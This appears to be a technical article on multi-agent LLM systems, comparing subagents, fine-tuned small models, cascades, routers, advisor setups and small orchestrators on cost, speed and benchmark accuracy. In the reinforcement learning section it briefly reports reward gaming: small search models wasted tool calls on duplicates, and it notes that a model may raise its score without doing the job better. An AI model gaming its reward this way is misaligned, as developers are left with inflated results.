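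Sol subagents helped most at the start of the NL2Repo tasks. After five minutes, the team with Sol subagents passed 47% of the tests, the team with Luna subagents 30% and Sol alone 17%. By 20 minutes, the Luna team had fallen behind Sol alone. The early lead depends on whether the benchmark tests modules separately. NL2Repo does, so a module counts as soon as one subagent finishes it. ProgramBench tests the whole program, which can't run without the file that connects the modules. The orchestrator typically wrote that file after 11.6 minutes when it had Sol subagents, compared with 9.0 minutes when it worked alone.

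It is still unclear whether teams are faster than single agents, even with newer orchestrators. Lyu and colleagues repeated the ProgramBench comparison using the same model in every role. With GPT-6 Sol, the team took 24 minutes and the single agent took 18. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the team took 52 minutes and the single agent took 61.

### Small models on local hardware

*Delegent* lowered costs by moving searching and testing to a small local model, but tasks took longer. With the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model as the subagent, the median DeepSWE task took 38 minutes instead of 25. Short SWE-bench Verified tasks took about twice as long, which Gu and Lin say may not suit interactive use.

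The delay probably arose because the calls to Qwen were slower or because fewer of them ran at the same time. It doesn't seem to come from extra steps, since Sol and Qwen together made about a quarter fewer model calls per DeepSWE task than Sol did without Qwen. Each copy of Qwen usually ran on one GPU and served several tasks at once, so a faster or less busy GPU might remove much of the delay.

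The harness also prioritized cost over speed. It instructed Sol to use blocking subagents and to start independent ones in the same turn, so that their reports came back together and Sol used no steps to check progress. On DeepSWE, this saved about $1.30 per task but added 13 minutes of waiting. That trade-off suits work that runs overnight, but not a developer who has nothing else to do while waiting.

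### Reasoning on the longest chain

Reasoning makes each step longer but can reduce the number of steps. Żywot and colleagues measured both effects with 8-billion-parameter models in every role. Averaged over five benchmarks, answering a question took 7.9 seconds without reasoning. Reasoning in the orchestrator raised this by 8%, to 8.5 seconds, while reasoning in the subagents raised it by 77%, to 14.0 seconds.

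The orchestrator's reasoning cut the average number of turns from 3.6 to 2.0, which offset most of the time it added. The subagents' reasoning didn't reduce the number of turns. The orchestrator still called them about three times per question, one after another, and each call now included extra text. These effects differed widely between benchmarks. On GAIA, the benchmark most like real agent work, orchestrator reasoning raised the time from 9.5 to 14.9 seconds, or 57%, and subagent reasoning more than doubled it.

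The small team was still much faster than a large model working alone. On GAIA, the team with a reasoning orchestrator matched the 23.0% accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter agent that reasoned and used the tools directly. The team took 14.9 seconds, and the large agent took 90.1. A single 8-billion-parameter agent with reasoning took 52.8 seconds, so model size explains less than half of the difference. The 8-billion-parameter agent was slower than the team mainly because it reread its full history at every turn, while the team's orchestrator worked from short summaries.

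### Subagents built for fast search

Code search is an obvious place to save time, since a coding agent must find a file before editing it. Cognition, which makes the coding tools Devin and Windsurf, reported in October 2025 that its agents often spent more than 60% of their first turn finding relevant code. If search takes 60% of that turn and becomes ten times faster, the turn takes 46% as long as before.

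*Introducing SWE-grep and SWE-grep-mini* (Pan, Baronio et al., 2025) describes two models that Cognition built for this job. Each can make eight tool calls at once and has at most four turns, the last of which is for the answer. One of these models could therefore run the 24 searches in the earlier example in exactly three turns, without six subagents. Increasing parallel calls from four to eight had let Cognition cut the turns from six to four without making the results worse.

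The models also generate text quickly. On hardware from the chip company Cerebras, SWE-grep produced over 650 tokens per second and SWE-grep-mini over 2,800, compared with 140 for Claude Haiku 4.5. A 300-token reply therefore takes about half a second with SWE-grep, a tenth of a second with the mini version and two seconds with Haiku. Running the search tools then takes up a large share of each step, so Cognition sped those up as well.

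The subagent returns a list of files and line ranges instead of a written summary, because a fast model's summary could contain a wrong conclusion. Pan and colleagues also penalized irrelevant results more than missing ones when scoring the models. They found that irrelevant text harmed the main agent more, since the agent could usually find anything missing with a few more searches. The agent will run those searches only if it realizes something is missing.

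On Cognition's own test set, the two models found relevant code as well as frontier models did, in about a tenth of the time. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the main agent, adding the search subagent made the work significantly faster without changing the number of coding tasks solved. In June 2026, *Fast Context*, Cognition's documentation for the Windsurf feature, still listed both models and advertised results in seconds rather than minutes.

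Others have adopted the same design. Morph's *WarpGrep*, a commercial search subagent, makes up to 36 tool calls in three turns. Microsoft has released FastContext, a family of models with 4 to 30 billion parameters that is separate from Cognition's similarly named feature. According to the model card *FastContext 1.0 4B SFT*, reading and searching took up 56% of the tool-using turns when GPT-5.4 worked alone.

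Small models don't always use parallel calls well. In *CodeScout*, Sutawika, Soni and colleagues (2026) trained open search models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and limited them to four or six turns. Rewarding parallel calls during training made the results worse, so they asked for them in the prompt instead. Cognition had seen small models quickly learn to make the maximum number of calls but waste many on duplicates. The largest CodeScout model scored 68.6 out of 100 for finding the right files on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 82.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the same harness.

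### When speed alone justifies a small model

A small model can be worth using for its speed even when it saves no money, if someone is waiting and its work is good enough. Cognition aims for a response within five seconds and estimates that the chance of a developer losing concentration rises by 10% with every further second. That figure is a rule of thumb, but cutting a search from a minute to five seconds clearly changes how people work with an agent.

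In a voice call, even a pause of two or three seconds is awkward, so the time to first token matters more than the time to finish the reply. Live customer support by text allows a little longer, but a customer who asks where a parcel is won't want to wait half a minute while a frontier model reasons.

Browser work is hard to divide because an agent usually has to see the page that one click produces before it can choose the next, so nearly every step adds to the total time. If a large model takes 8 seconds per click and a small one takes 3, forty clicks take the large model over five minutes and the small model two. At those speeds, the small model finishes sooner as long as it needs fewer than about 2.7 times as many steps, a limit that Haiku 4.5 exceeded on ProgramBench.

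Even in these products, some work isn't urgent. A support system can wait until the customer hangs up to write notes on the call, label the ticket and check the transcript. A slow subagent does no harm there, so the developer can choose the model on price and quality alone.

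## Adapting a small model to one role

Cognition's search models are fast partly because they only search. A developer who needs the same job done thousands of times a day can also adapt a small model to it, by rewriting the model's instructions or training it further. This can bring a cheap model close to a frontier model's performance in that one role. But adapting the model costs money upfront, and a cheaper general model may come out before the savings cover that cost.

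### The argument for specialized small models

In June 2025, Belcak and colleagues (2025), in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, argued that small models should handle most of the calls in agent systems. By "small" they mean a model that runs on an ordinary consumer device fast enough to serve one user, which in 2025 covered most models below 10 billion parameters. They make three claims:

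- Small models are capable enough. Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, matched 30-billion-parameter models on commonsense reasoning and programming while running about 15 times as fast.
- Small models suit the work better. An agent's prompts confine the model to a narrow range of tasks, so most of a large model's abilities go unused. The harness also expects tool calls in one exact format, and a model trained on only that format is less likely to slip into another.
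- Small models cost less. Running a 7-billion-parameter model is 10 to 30 times cheaper than running one with 70 to 175 billion, and fine-tuning it takes only a few GPU-hours.

The most common objection is that a larger model of the same generation understands language better, so it will outperform a small one even on a narrow task. Belcak and colleagues reply that a developer can fine-tune the small model for that task, or let it reason for longer because its tokens are cheap. They add that agent systems break problems into pieces so simple that broad understanding hardly matters. Many searches are that simple, but writing a module in a new program is not, and Luna did badly at it.

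Belcak and colleagues take an economic objection more seriously. A provider that serves one general model to thousands of customers can keep its GPUs busy, while a company's specialized model may sit idle for much of the day, and the company also has to pay people to run it. The researchers call this objection valid and the question open, though they expect better scheduling software and falling setup costs to help small models. They also concede that large models have a head start that may be hard to overcome.

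The paper comes from NVIDIA, which sells the GPUs that companies would need to run their own models. Two of the model families it praises, Nemotron-H and Hymba, are NVIDIA's own. NVIDIA also sells GPUs to the providers of frontier models, so it has a financial interest in those models too.

Belcak and colleagues estimated that specialized small models could reliably handle 60% of the model calls in MetaGPT, an open-source agent that imitates a software company. They estimated 40% and 70% for two other agents. They based these estimates on what each agent does and didn't test them by replacing any calls.

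Later experiments support the argument for narrow, repetitive work. In Delegent, a 2-billion-parameter model searched code and ran tests without lowering the number of tasks solved, and it needed no special training. In *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost*, Gibson and Elmalaha tested a fine-tuned model at Airbnb, with about 2 billion active parameters, that checks whether content breaks the company's rules on pricing and payment. It matched the quality of frontier models, took under 100 milliseconds, and cost about 1% as much. The evidence for using small models by default is weaker, since the smallest executors in AgentCARD failed on financial documents and software bugs even with a good plan.

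### From logged calls to a trained model

Belcak and colleagues also describe how to move work from a large model to small ones:

1. Log every model call that isn't part of a conversation with a user, including the prompt, the reply and any tool calls.
2. Collect 10,000 to 100,000 examples and remove personal or confidential data.
3. Group similar calls with clustering software to find recurring tasks, such as summarizing one type of document.
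4. Choose a small model for each task, considering its abilities, its license and the hardware it needs.
5. Fine-tune it on the examples for that task, perhaps by training it to imitate the large model's answers.
6. Repeat this with new data as the work changes.

The first three steps are useful even to a developer who never trains a model, because they show which calls are frequent enough to be worth moving to a smaller one. But the list has no separate step for testing the trained model inside the agent before it takes over. The logs will contain the large model's mistakes, which the small model will learn to repeat. Belcak and colleagues suggest keeping only examples from jobs that succeeded as a whole, which removes some of those mistakes.

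Besides fine-tuning, developers can adapt a model by rewriting its instructions, which costs less and is quicker to undo. They can also use reinforcement learning, which takes more effort than fine-tuning but can teach a model things that no transcript shows.

### Rewriting the instructions

A prompt that works for a frontier model may omit things that a weaker model needs to be told. Nambiar (2026) tested this on a banking benchmark in *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost*. He adapted the instructions to each model, since different models can fail in different ways on the same prompt. In one configuration, he also sent difficult situations to a larger model. He measured success and total inference cost at three budget settings, using tasks he had set aside while adapting the instructions.

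The 7% in the title covers only inference, not the developer's time. A company that spends $1,000 a month on a frontier model would save $930 a month, and could need several months to recover the cost of a week of a developer's work. The method also needs a way to tell successful runs from failed ones, which a benchmark provides but a company usually has to build for itself.

Smaller tests had similar results. In *Tau² Benchmark*, Hejman (2025) made subtle changes to the written policies that a simulated customer service agent follows, and GPT-5-mini's success rate rose by more than 20%. In *distilling claude into local models*, Tunguz used software to repeatedly rewrite gpt-oss-20b's prompt based on Claude's grades of the model's tool calls. The model's choice of tools matched Claude's 12% of the time after the first phase and 93% after the third, with no more than 50 examples per phase.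 These percentages measure how well the model imitated Claude, which isn't quite the same as doing the job correctly.

Some distinctions are hard to put into instructions. Gibson and Elmalaha compare the problem to a school exercise in which children write directions for making a peanut butter and jelly sandwich and the teacher finds a way to misread every one. *FiMI* (2026), which describes a model for India's payment system, similarly concludes that training on the payment network's own terms, rules and data would make a model more stable in real use.

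### Fine-tuning on a stronger model's outputs

Fine-tuning trains a model further on examples of the desired replies. Dennis, Patil and colleagues (2026) used it in *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights* to teach small models three customer service procedures: booking a trip, troubleshooting Zoom, and processing an insurance claim.

The researchers drew each procedure as a flowchart, with 14 steps each for travel and Zoom and 55 for insurance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote thousands of sample conversations, each following one path through a flowchart. The researchers trained a small Qwen model on these conversations until it could follow the procedure with only a one-line prompt, such as an instruction to be a helpful travel booking assistant. They call this compiling the procedure into the model.

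They compared the compiled models with two setups using Sonnet 4.5. In one, an ordinary program tracked the conversation's place in the flowchart and gave Sonnet instructions for the current step. In the other, Sonnet received the whole flowchart in its prompt and had to keep track of the steps itself. Each system served 200 simulated customers per procedure, and Sonnet scored the conversations from 1 to 5. A conversation counted as failed if it scored 3 or less for task success.

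| Procedure | System | Task success | Failed | Time | Cost (compiled model = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | Compiled, 3 billion parameters | 4.11 | 5.5% | 69 s | 1 |
| | Sonnet, step by step | 4.17 | 24.0% | 65 s | 77 |
| | Sonnet, whole flowchart | 4.53 | – | 56 s | 128 |
| Zoom | Compiled, 8 billion parameters | 4.50 | 11.0% | 30 s | 1 |
| | Sonnet, step by step | 4.62 | 9.0% | 52 s | about 155 |
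| | Sonnet, whole flowchart | 4.92 | – | 36 s | 296 |
| Insurance | Compiled, 8 billion parameters | 4.47 | 9.0% | 43 s | 1 |
| | Sonnet, step by step | 4.42 | 17.0% | 121 s | 249 |
| | Sonnet, whole flowchart | 4.78 | – | 53 s | 462 |

The compiled models did about as well as step-by-step Sonnet, but Sonnet with the whole flowchart was better at all three procedures. The 3-billion-parameter model handled changes and ambiguity less well than either version of Sonnet. The 8-billion-parameter model largely closed that gap, but was less accurate on Zoom's details, scoring 4.26 against 4.75 for step-by-step Sonnet.

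The failure rates are weaker evidence about training than they seem, because the 3-billion-parameter travel model failed in only 4.5% of conversations when Dennis and colleagues ran it untrained, with a program guiding it step by step. Sonnet's 24% failure rate may therefore reflect how that particular program chose the next step. Training did improve the small model's average scores, raising task success from 3.93 to 4.11.

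Sonnet wrote the training data, played the customers and judged the results, which could favor models that sound like Sonnet. GPT-4.1 scored the same conversations with similar results. But the accuracy score measures only whether the agent remembered what the customer said. In one of the paper's sample conversations, the compiled travel agent places Kyoto's Gion Festival in late May or early June, when it is actually in July, and the judge still gave it full marks for task success.

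There is also some evidence from real customers. Bacudo (2026), in *Backbase banking AI beats GPT-4.1 in live deployment*, reported on a 12-billion-parameter model that the software company Backbase ran at a large American financial institution for seven months. In a sample of 3,297 interactions, the share of queries it resolved was 7.1 percentage points higher than GPT-4.1's. Backbase conducted the study itself, and GPT-4.1 was more than a year old when the results came out.

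### Why a fixed procedure suits fine-tuning

Developers can use a flowchart to list what a model will have to do. The travel procedure has 86 paths without repeated steps, the Zoom procedure has 60 and the insurance procedure has 2,381. Dennis and colleagues could generate examples from these paths without waiting for real logs. They needed between 1,900 and 6,300 training conversations, fewer than Belcak and colleagues' rule of thumb.

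A compiled model also doesn't need the procedure in its prompt. Sonnet processed the flowchart at every turn, which roughly doubled its token use for travel and multiplied it by about seven for insurance. The longer the procedure, the more a company saves by training it into the model. However, the cost ratios in the table are probably too high because they use Sonnet's standard input price. The flowchart comes at the start of every request, so prompt caching would make most of that repeated input much cheaper.

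No such list of paths exists for searching an unfamiliar repository, because each step depends on what the last one found. In *Domain-Adapted Hybrid Mamba–Attention SLM for Legal Billing Review*, Gattupalli notes that most evidence for specialized small models comes from extracting a single field from a document, an even simpler job than these procedures. Gattupalli applies a specialized small model to a full review of law firms' bills, which includes nine types of task.

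Gattupalli used LoRA, a cheaper form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Belcak and colleagues also recommend it. Dennis and colleagues trained all the parameters instead, because they had found in a separate study that LoRA didn't teach multistep procedures well enough. LoRA may still be enough for a subagent that only needs to sort messages or use a particular format.

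### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the subtask many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring behavior more likely. The developer needs a reliable way to score the result, but not examples of the right steps. The method suits search, where many sequences of steps can lead to the right file, and Cognition used it to train SWE-grep.

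The scoring can also draw on expert judgment. In *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to pick out the information in financial documents that matters to an investor. Experienced investors make such judgments routinely but find them hard to explain. The researchers, from the investment firm Bridgewater, worked with the AI company Thinking Machines and trained the model on examples that experts had labeled.

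One project combined reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation, in which the model being trained writes its own answers and stronger models provide token-by-token corrections. The training therefore addresses mistakes the model actually makes, whereas ordinary fine-tuning shows it only good answers from other sources. The trained model outperformed frontier models on the project's filtering tasks at a fraction of the cost. Experts' time is a large part of the preparation for a project like this.

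A model may also learn to raise its score without doing the job better, as Cognition's small models did with their duplicate searches.

The company Noeri sells this kind of adaptation. Its *A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs* (2026) describes a system that automatically improves an open model's training data, harness and parameters for one use. On a benchmark of business operations, an adapted DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed 50.4% of tasks at 2 cents per task, while Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest effort completed 35.8% at 39 cents. Unlike Backbase, Noeri compared its adapted model with a current one, but it ran the tests itself, and the cost per task presumably excludes the cost of adaptation.

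### The break-even volume

Adapting a model pays off once it has handled enough calls:

break-even volume = preparation cost / (cost per call before − cost per call after)

Dennis and colleagues spent $50 to $80 preparing each model, about $40 of it on generating conversations and the rest on training. A travel conversation cost $0.133 on Sonnet with the whole flowchart and $0.001 on the compiled model. At a saving of $0.132 per conversation, the preparation pays for itself after about 380 to 600 conversations. They report breaking even within 500 conversations for every procedure, but this holds only near the low end of the preparation cost.

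The $80 leaves out the larger expense of labor. Someone has to draw the flowchart, read the sample conversations and test the result. If that takes a developer a week and costs $4,000, the total preparation cost is $4,080.

The other expense is an idle GPU. Dennis and colleagues assume a GPU that costs $2.50 an hour, or $60 a day, and is always fully occupied. At $0.001 per conversation, the GPU would have to handle nearly 60,000 conversations a day. A company that has 1,000 conversations a day and rents the GPU around the clock pays $0.06 for each.

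The table shows the break-even volume for the travel model in both situations. The two Haiku rows assume that Haiku gets the same prompt as Sonnet and writes equally long replies, and they allow for Haiku 5.5's larger token counts. None of the figures include prompt caching.

| General model replaced | Its cost per conversation | Break-even, GPU fully occupied | Break-even, 1,000 conversations a day |
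|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $0.133 | 31,000 | 56,000 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $0.044 | 94,000 | Never |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | about $0.006 | 860,000 | Never |

Replacing Sonnet 4.5 pays off in either case, after about eight weeks for the company with 1,000 conversations a day. But the company should first check whether Haiku 5.5 can follow the flowchart well enough. If it can, renting the GPU would cost less than using Haiku only above 10,000 conversations a day. The economic objection that Belcak and colleagues left open is stronger now than when they wrote.

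Airbnb's classifier is well past such thresholds. It handles thousands of calls a minute, or more than a million a day, and must return each score within 200 milliseconds. A subagent that searches a repository a few hundred times a day has far less volume.

### When prices or tasks change

When Dennis and colleagues published their results in May 2026, Haiku 4.5 was Anthropic's cheapest current model. Haiku 5.5 came out five months later and raised the break-even volume in the example ninefold, although the compiled model had not changed. A company still recovering its preparation cost in October would have lost most of the expected saving.

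A small model trained for one role stays the same while new general models improve. In late November 2026, PYMNTS's *Small AI Models Give Banks a Way to Keep Sensitive Data In-House* covered new small models from three companies in a single week, all able to run on a laptop or a single chip. Training examples and tests stay useful longer than the trained model, because a developer can reuse them with a newer one.

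A model trained for one task can become outdated when the task changes. If Zoom moves a setting to another menu, a model trained on the old menus will keep sending people to the wrong place. With a general model, a developer can correct the prompt in minutes. Retraining the small model takes 30 to 50 minutes on eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs, or three to four hours on one older A100, and someone has to check the new version.

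Suppose the travel procedure changes every month, and each update costs $80 for data and training plus $800 for a day of a developer's time. Even with a fully occupied GPU, the compiled model then needs about 6,700 conversations a month to cover the cost of its updates if the alternative is Sonnet 4.5, and about 190,000 if the alternative is Haiku 5.5.

A small model trained on one orchestrator's briefs may do worse with a new one that words its requests differently or leaves out details the old one always included. In AgentCARD, even an untuned Qwen model did far worse under one planner than under the other three. Anyone who trains a subagent should therefore include briefs from several orchestrators, or expect to retrain it when the orchestrator changes.

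## Systems in which the small model answers first or leads

In most of the systems described so far, a strong model leads and delegates work to small ones. In other systems, a small model can attempt the task first, do the whole task with occasional advice from a strong model, or lead a team of stronger models. A program can also choose between a small and a large model before either starts. These arrangements differ mainly in what decides when the strong model gets involved, and their failures tend to come from that decision.

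### Cascades

In a cascade, the small model gets the whole request and answers it. A check then either accepts the answer, which goes to the user, or rejects it, in which case the large model gets the same request and starts over. The check may be a test suite, another model's judgment or a confidence score based on the small model's token probabilities. If it accepts a share *a* of the answers, the expected cost per request is:

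expected cost = c_small + c_check + (1 − *a*) · c_large

The cascade runs the small model on every query, so it saves money only if *a*, the share of answers the check accepts, is greater than (c_small + c_check) / c_large. If the check is free and the small model costs a quarter as much as the large one, the check must accept more than 25% of the answers. Haiku 5.5 costs a fortieth as much as Opus 5.5, which lowers the threshold to 2.5% if both models use the same number of tokens. Trying the small model first now costs so little that the main concern is quality.

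Suppose a small model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a check on its answers accepts 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. The check then accepts 630 right answers and 120 wrong ones, and sends the other 250 questions to the large model. If the large model gets 90% of those right, the cascade answers 855 questions correctly, compared with 900 for the large model alone. At 1 cent per question for the small model and 20 cents for the large one, the cascade costs an average of 6 cents per question instead of 20.

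Of the cascade's 145 wrong answers, 120 came from the small model and passed the check. The large model never sees those questions, so even a perfect one would raise the number of correct answers only to 880. When the small model is wrong with low confidence, the cascade spends an extra 20 cents and usually gets a better answer, but confident errors reach the user uncorrected.

FrugalGPT (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known early cascade. It trained a scoring model to predict whether an answer was right, then searched for the best sequence of models and cutoff scores. Its experiments used sequences of three models. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) tested whether a cascade needs three, using eight models, nine kinds of score and five sets of questions. Cascades of two models scored 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points higher than the best single model for the same budget. Allowing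 a third model usually didn't help, and never added more than 0.43 points on average.

Bouchard also measured how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless score has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. For the first model in the selected two-model cascades, the confidence scores had AUROCs of only 0.63 to 0.80, so when a right answer was paired with a wrong one, the wrong one scored at least as high 20% to 37% of the time.

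A good score must also pick out questions that the large model can answer. Bouchard derives a formula for how much a two-model cascade gains over escalating the same share of questions at random, averaged over all possible shares:

gain = p_small(1 − p_small)(A_small − ½) − p_large(1 − p_large)(A_large − ½)

Here *p* is each model's accuracy, and A_small and A_large are the same score's AUROCs for the small and large models' answers. With accuracies of 70% and 90%, and AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.65, the gain is 5.25 − 1.35 = 3.9 points. If the score mostly reflects how hard a question is, A_large rises and the gain shrinks, because the cascade escalates questions that the large model also gets wrong.

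An agent can apply the same idea to single steps. In *ReDAct* (2026), the small model proposes the next action, and the harness calculates the small model's uncertainty from the token probabilities. If the uncertainty is above a threshold, the large model reasons about that step from scratch. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) estimates the small model's chance of success while it is still writing, so the system can stop a failing attempt early. Both methods need token probabilities, which some providers don't offer. To take over a single step, the large model also has to read the history, often without a cache.

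A cascade works best when the check on the small model's answer relies on something more reliable than the model's confidence. For example, there is good reason to escalate if the small model's fix for the sales tax bug fails the shop's tests. The harness should then undo the failed changes before the large model starts. It can't undo some actions, such as paying a refund, so a cascade is a poor choice for an agent that pays refunds.

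### Routers

Unlike a cascade, a router picks one model before any work begins, so it never needs a second attempt. But it has to estimate the difficulty from the request alone. RouteLLM, an early example published by Isaac Ong and colleagues in 2024, learned to choose between a strong and a weak model from records of which answers people preferred.

The difficulty of a task is often clear from a chat message, but less clear from a bug report. Of two reports of the same length, one may need a one-line change and the other a week of work, and nobody knows which is which until an agent has looked at the code.

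A router can avoid this problem by choosing a model again during the task. Khalil's *Subtask-Specific Routing* describes an experimental router for LiteLLM, software that connects applications to many providers' models. The router uses the agent's recent tool calls to infer whether it is exploring, testing or editing. It sends exploration to DeepSeek V4 Flash, testing to Claude Haiku 4.5 and editing to Claude Opus 5. The router chooses by simple rules, so routing adds almost no cost.

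On the nine of 12 SWE-bench Verified tasks that both setups solved, the router cost $1.51 and Opus alone cost $2.82, a saving of 46%. Over all 12 tasks, DeepSeek took 73% of the router's turns for $0.14, while Opus took 14% for $2.56. Each of those Opus turns cost about 4.7 cents, compared with 2.5 cents when Opus worked alone. The two per-turn figures cover different tasks, but the gap is probably partly because Opus has to catch up on whatever the cheaper models have read since its last turn.

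### Advisors

In the advisor setup, a small model does the whole task. When it gets stuck or faces an important decision, it calls a strong model, the advisor, which reads the work so far and replies with advice. Anthropic has offered this as a tool since April 2026. The small model decides when to call the tool, and Anthropic's server then sends the full transcript to the advisor. The advisor can't use tools and usually returns 400 to 700 tokens of text.

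Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) reports results for BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 19.7% alone and 41.2% with Opus 4.6 as its advisor. Haiku with the advisor cost 85% less than Sonnet 4.6 alone and scored 29% lower, which implies that Sonnet scored about 58%. Per correct answer, Haiku with the advisor cost about a fifth as much as Sonnet.

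Sonnet 4.6, a stronger executor, scored 2.7 points higher on a set of programming tasks with an Opus advisor than it did alone, at 11.9% lower cost. But Anthropic turned Sonnet's reasoning off only when it had an advisor, which may explain some of the saving.

Anthropic has since released stronger versions of all three models. Its *Advisor tool* documentation now includes an example that pairs Haiku 5.5 with Opus 5.5. The documentation also says that an advisor helps less as the small model's ability approaches the advisor's, so Haiku 5.5 may gain less than Haiku 4.5 did.

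The fall in Haiku's price also makes advice a much larger share of the bill. If Haiku 5.5 takes 40 steps, starting with 20,000 tokens of context and adding 2,000 per step, the run costs about $0.04. Opus 5.5 would cost $1.08 for the same steps. The table shows how consulting Opus changes the cost of the Haiku run, assuming each reply takes 1,600 tokens including reasoning and the advisor doesn't use caching.

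| Arrangement | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Haiku alone | $0.04 |
| Haiku, one consultation at 50,000 tokens | $0.27 |
| Haiku, three consultations at 30,000, 60,000 and 90,000 tokens | $0.85 |
| Opus alone | $1.08 |

Consulting Opus three times uses up most of the saving, because Opus reads the whole transcript each time. Anthropic offers caching for the advisor and says it starts to save money at about three calls.

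Small models also have trouble asking for advice at the right time. Anthropic found that when Haiku 4.5 hadn't consulted the advisor in its first turn, a reminder before the second turn raised its pass rate by about 7 percentage points. After the reminder, the model asked for advice immediately in nearly every run. On tasks where the model normally first asked at turn 7 or later, a reminder that early was associated with a drop of 3 to 4 points, perhaps because the advisor had too little to read.

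### The three compared on agent tasks

Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Your Advisor*, tested cascades, a router and several kinds of advisor, all with Gemini 3 Flash at low reasoning effort as the cheap model and Gemini 3.1 Pro at high effort as the strong one. The table shows results for 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, averaged over three runs. The last column shows the share of tasks that would be solved at the same cost by assigning tasks to Pro or Flash at random.

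| Arrangement | Solved | Cost for 50 tasks | Cost per solved task | Random mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash alone | 18.0% | $11.48 | $1.28 | – |
| Pro alone | 62.0% | $45.90 | $1.48 | – |
| Cascade, FrugalGPT method | 31.3% | $22.61 | $1.44 | 32% |
| Cascade, AutoMix method | 52.0% | $59.68 | $2.30 | – |
| Router, RouteLLM method | 30.0% | $25.03 | $1.67 | 35% |
| Advisor, system's own model decides when to ask | 29.3% | $15.77 | $1.08 | 23% |
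| Advisor, fixed rule | 41.3% | $21.50 | $1.04 | 31% |
| Advisor, learned timing (ARIA) | 48.0% | $22.09 | $0.92 | 32% |
| Advisor at every opportunity, up to 10 times | 54.7% | $27.81 | $1.02 | 39% |

The FrugalGPT cascade and the router did no better than random choice on these bugs. AutoMix, in which the small model checks its own answer, cost more than running both models on every task ($57.38). AutoMix solved 22.0% of the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench and Flash alone solved 21.3%, so the check evidently caught few of Flash's failures.

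Routing worked better in customer service. On 40 telecom support tasks, the router solved 88.3%, compared with about 79% for a random mix at the same cost. ARIA solved 93.3% for $7.77, while Pro alone solved 98.3% for $22.50.

ARIA is a small program that decides when the cheap agent gets advice. It can intervene before each new instruction, when progress stalls and just before the agent submits its result. At each of these points it considers how far the task has come, whether the latest output shows an error and whether the agent has already had advice, which gives 24 possible situations. It learned by trial and error when advice was worthwhile, with this reward:

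reward = 1 if the agent solved the task, otherwise 0, minus a fixed charge per consultation

The timing of advice mattered a great deal. When the system consulted about as often as ARIA but at random moments, it solved only 28.0% of the bugs. When its own coordinating model chose when to consult, it asked for advice only 0.41 times per task, usually in the final third. The best moments also depend on the work. More than half of ARIA's consultations on software bugs came just before submission, while most of those in customer service came mid-conversation.

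Flash often didn't follow good advice. This was the main cause of 58% of ARIA's remaining failures on SWE-bench, and of 71% when Flash got advice at every opportunity. Even so, asking for advice up to 10 times raised the share of tasks solved by 6.7 percentage points over ARIA and cost about a quarter more, which many developers would accept. But in customer service, more frequent advice lowered the success rate.

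These tests used only one pair of models and 40 to 50 tasks per benchmark. ARIA also had an advantage because it was trained on other tasks from the same benchmarks. The fixed rule triggers a request for advice at the start, at the end and whenever progress stalls. It needs no training, so it is a reasonable first choice for a developer.

### Small models trained to lead

A small orchestrator could be cheaper than a strong one because the orchestrator usually rereads the most text. With a small orchestrator, the strong models read only the short requests it sends them. It is difficult, though, to send the right requests to the right models.

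*ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025) presents Orchestrator-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model trained for this role. It receives the user's question and any preferences about cost, speed or tools. At each turn it can search, run code or send a request to another model, such as GPT-5, GPT-5-mini or a specialist in mathematics or programming.

Su and colleagues used reinforcement learning, with a reward that covers correctness, cost, time and the user's preferences:

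reward = 0 if the answer is wrong; otherwise, the sum of weight × score for correctness, cost, time and the use of each tool

The training software rescales each score so that the lowest in a batch of attempts becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Cheaper and faster attempts get higher scores. The software weights the scores by what the user wants. Someone worried about privacy might give a high weight to searching local files, while someone in a hurry would give more weight to time. A wrong answer gets no reward, even if it cost little, so the model can't raise its reward by giving up early.

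According to NVIDIA's *Train Small Orchestration Agents to Solve Big Problems*, 552 synthetic problems and 1,296 prompts were enough for training. The table gives results on the text-only part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many academic fields. Costs are averaged over that exam and a second set of questions.

| Model in charge | What it can use | Score | Cost per question |
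|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | Search and code | 4.7% | 1.3 cents |
| GPT-5 | Search and code | 35.1% | 30.2 cents |
| GPT-5 | Search, code and other models | 21.2% | 17.8 cents |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | Search, code and other models | 30.6% | 27.6 cents |
| Orchestrator-8B | Search, code and other models | 37.1% | 9.2 cents |

GPT-5 answered some of Orchestrator-8B's requests, so the 37.1% doesn't mean that an 8-billion-parameter model has more knowledge than GPT-5. Training mainly taught the small model when to call GPT-5. A chart in an earlier version of *ToolOrchestra* shows that the untrained Qwen3-8B sent 73% of its model calls to GPT-5, while Orchestrator-8B sent 33%. GPT-5 did badly as an orchestrator partly because it sent 66% of its calls to GPT-5-mini.

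Orchestrator-8B's score also depends on which models it can call. When Su and colleagues gave it a set that it hadn't used in training and that didn't include GPT-5, its score fell to 22.0%. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the new models, scored 19.8% with only search and code, and cost more than twice as much. With both sets of models, the small orchestrator scored about two points higher than a strong model from the set working alone.

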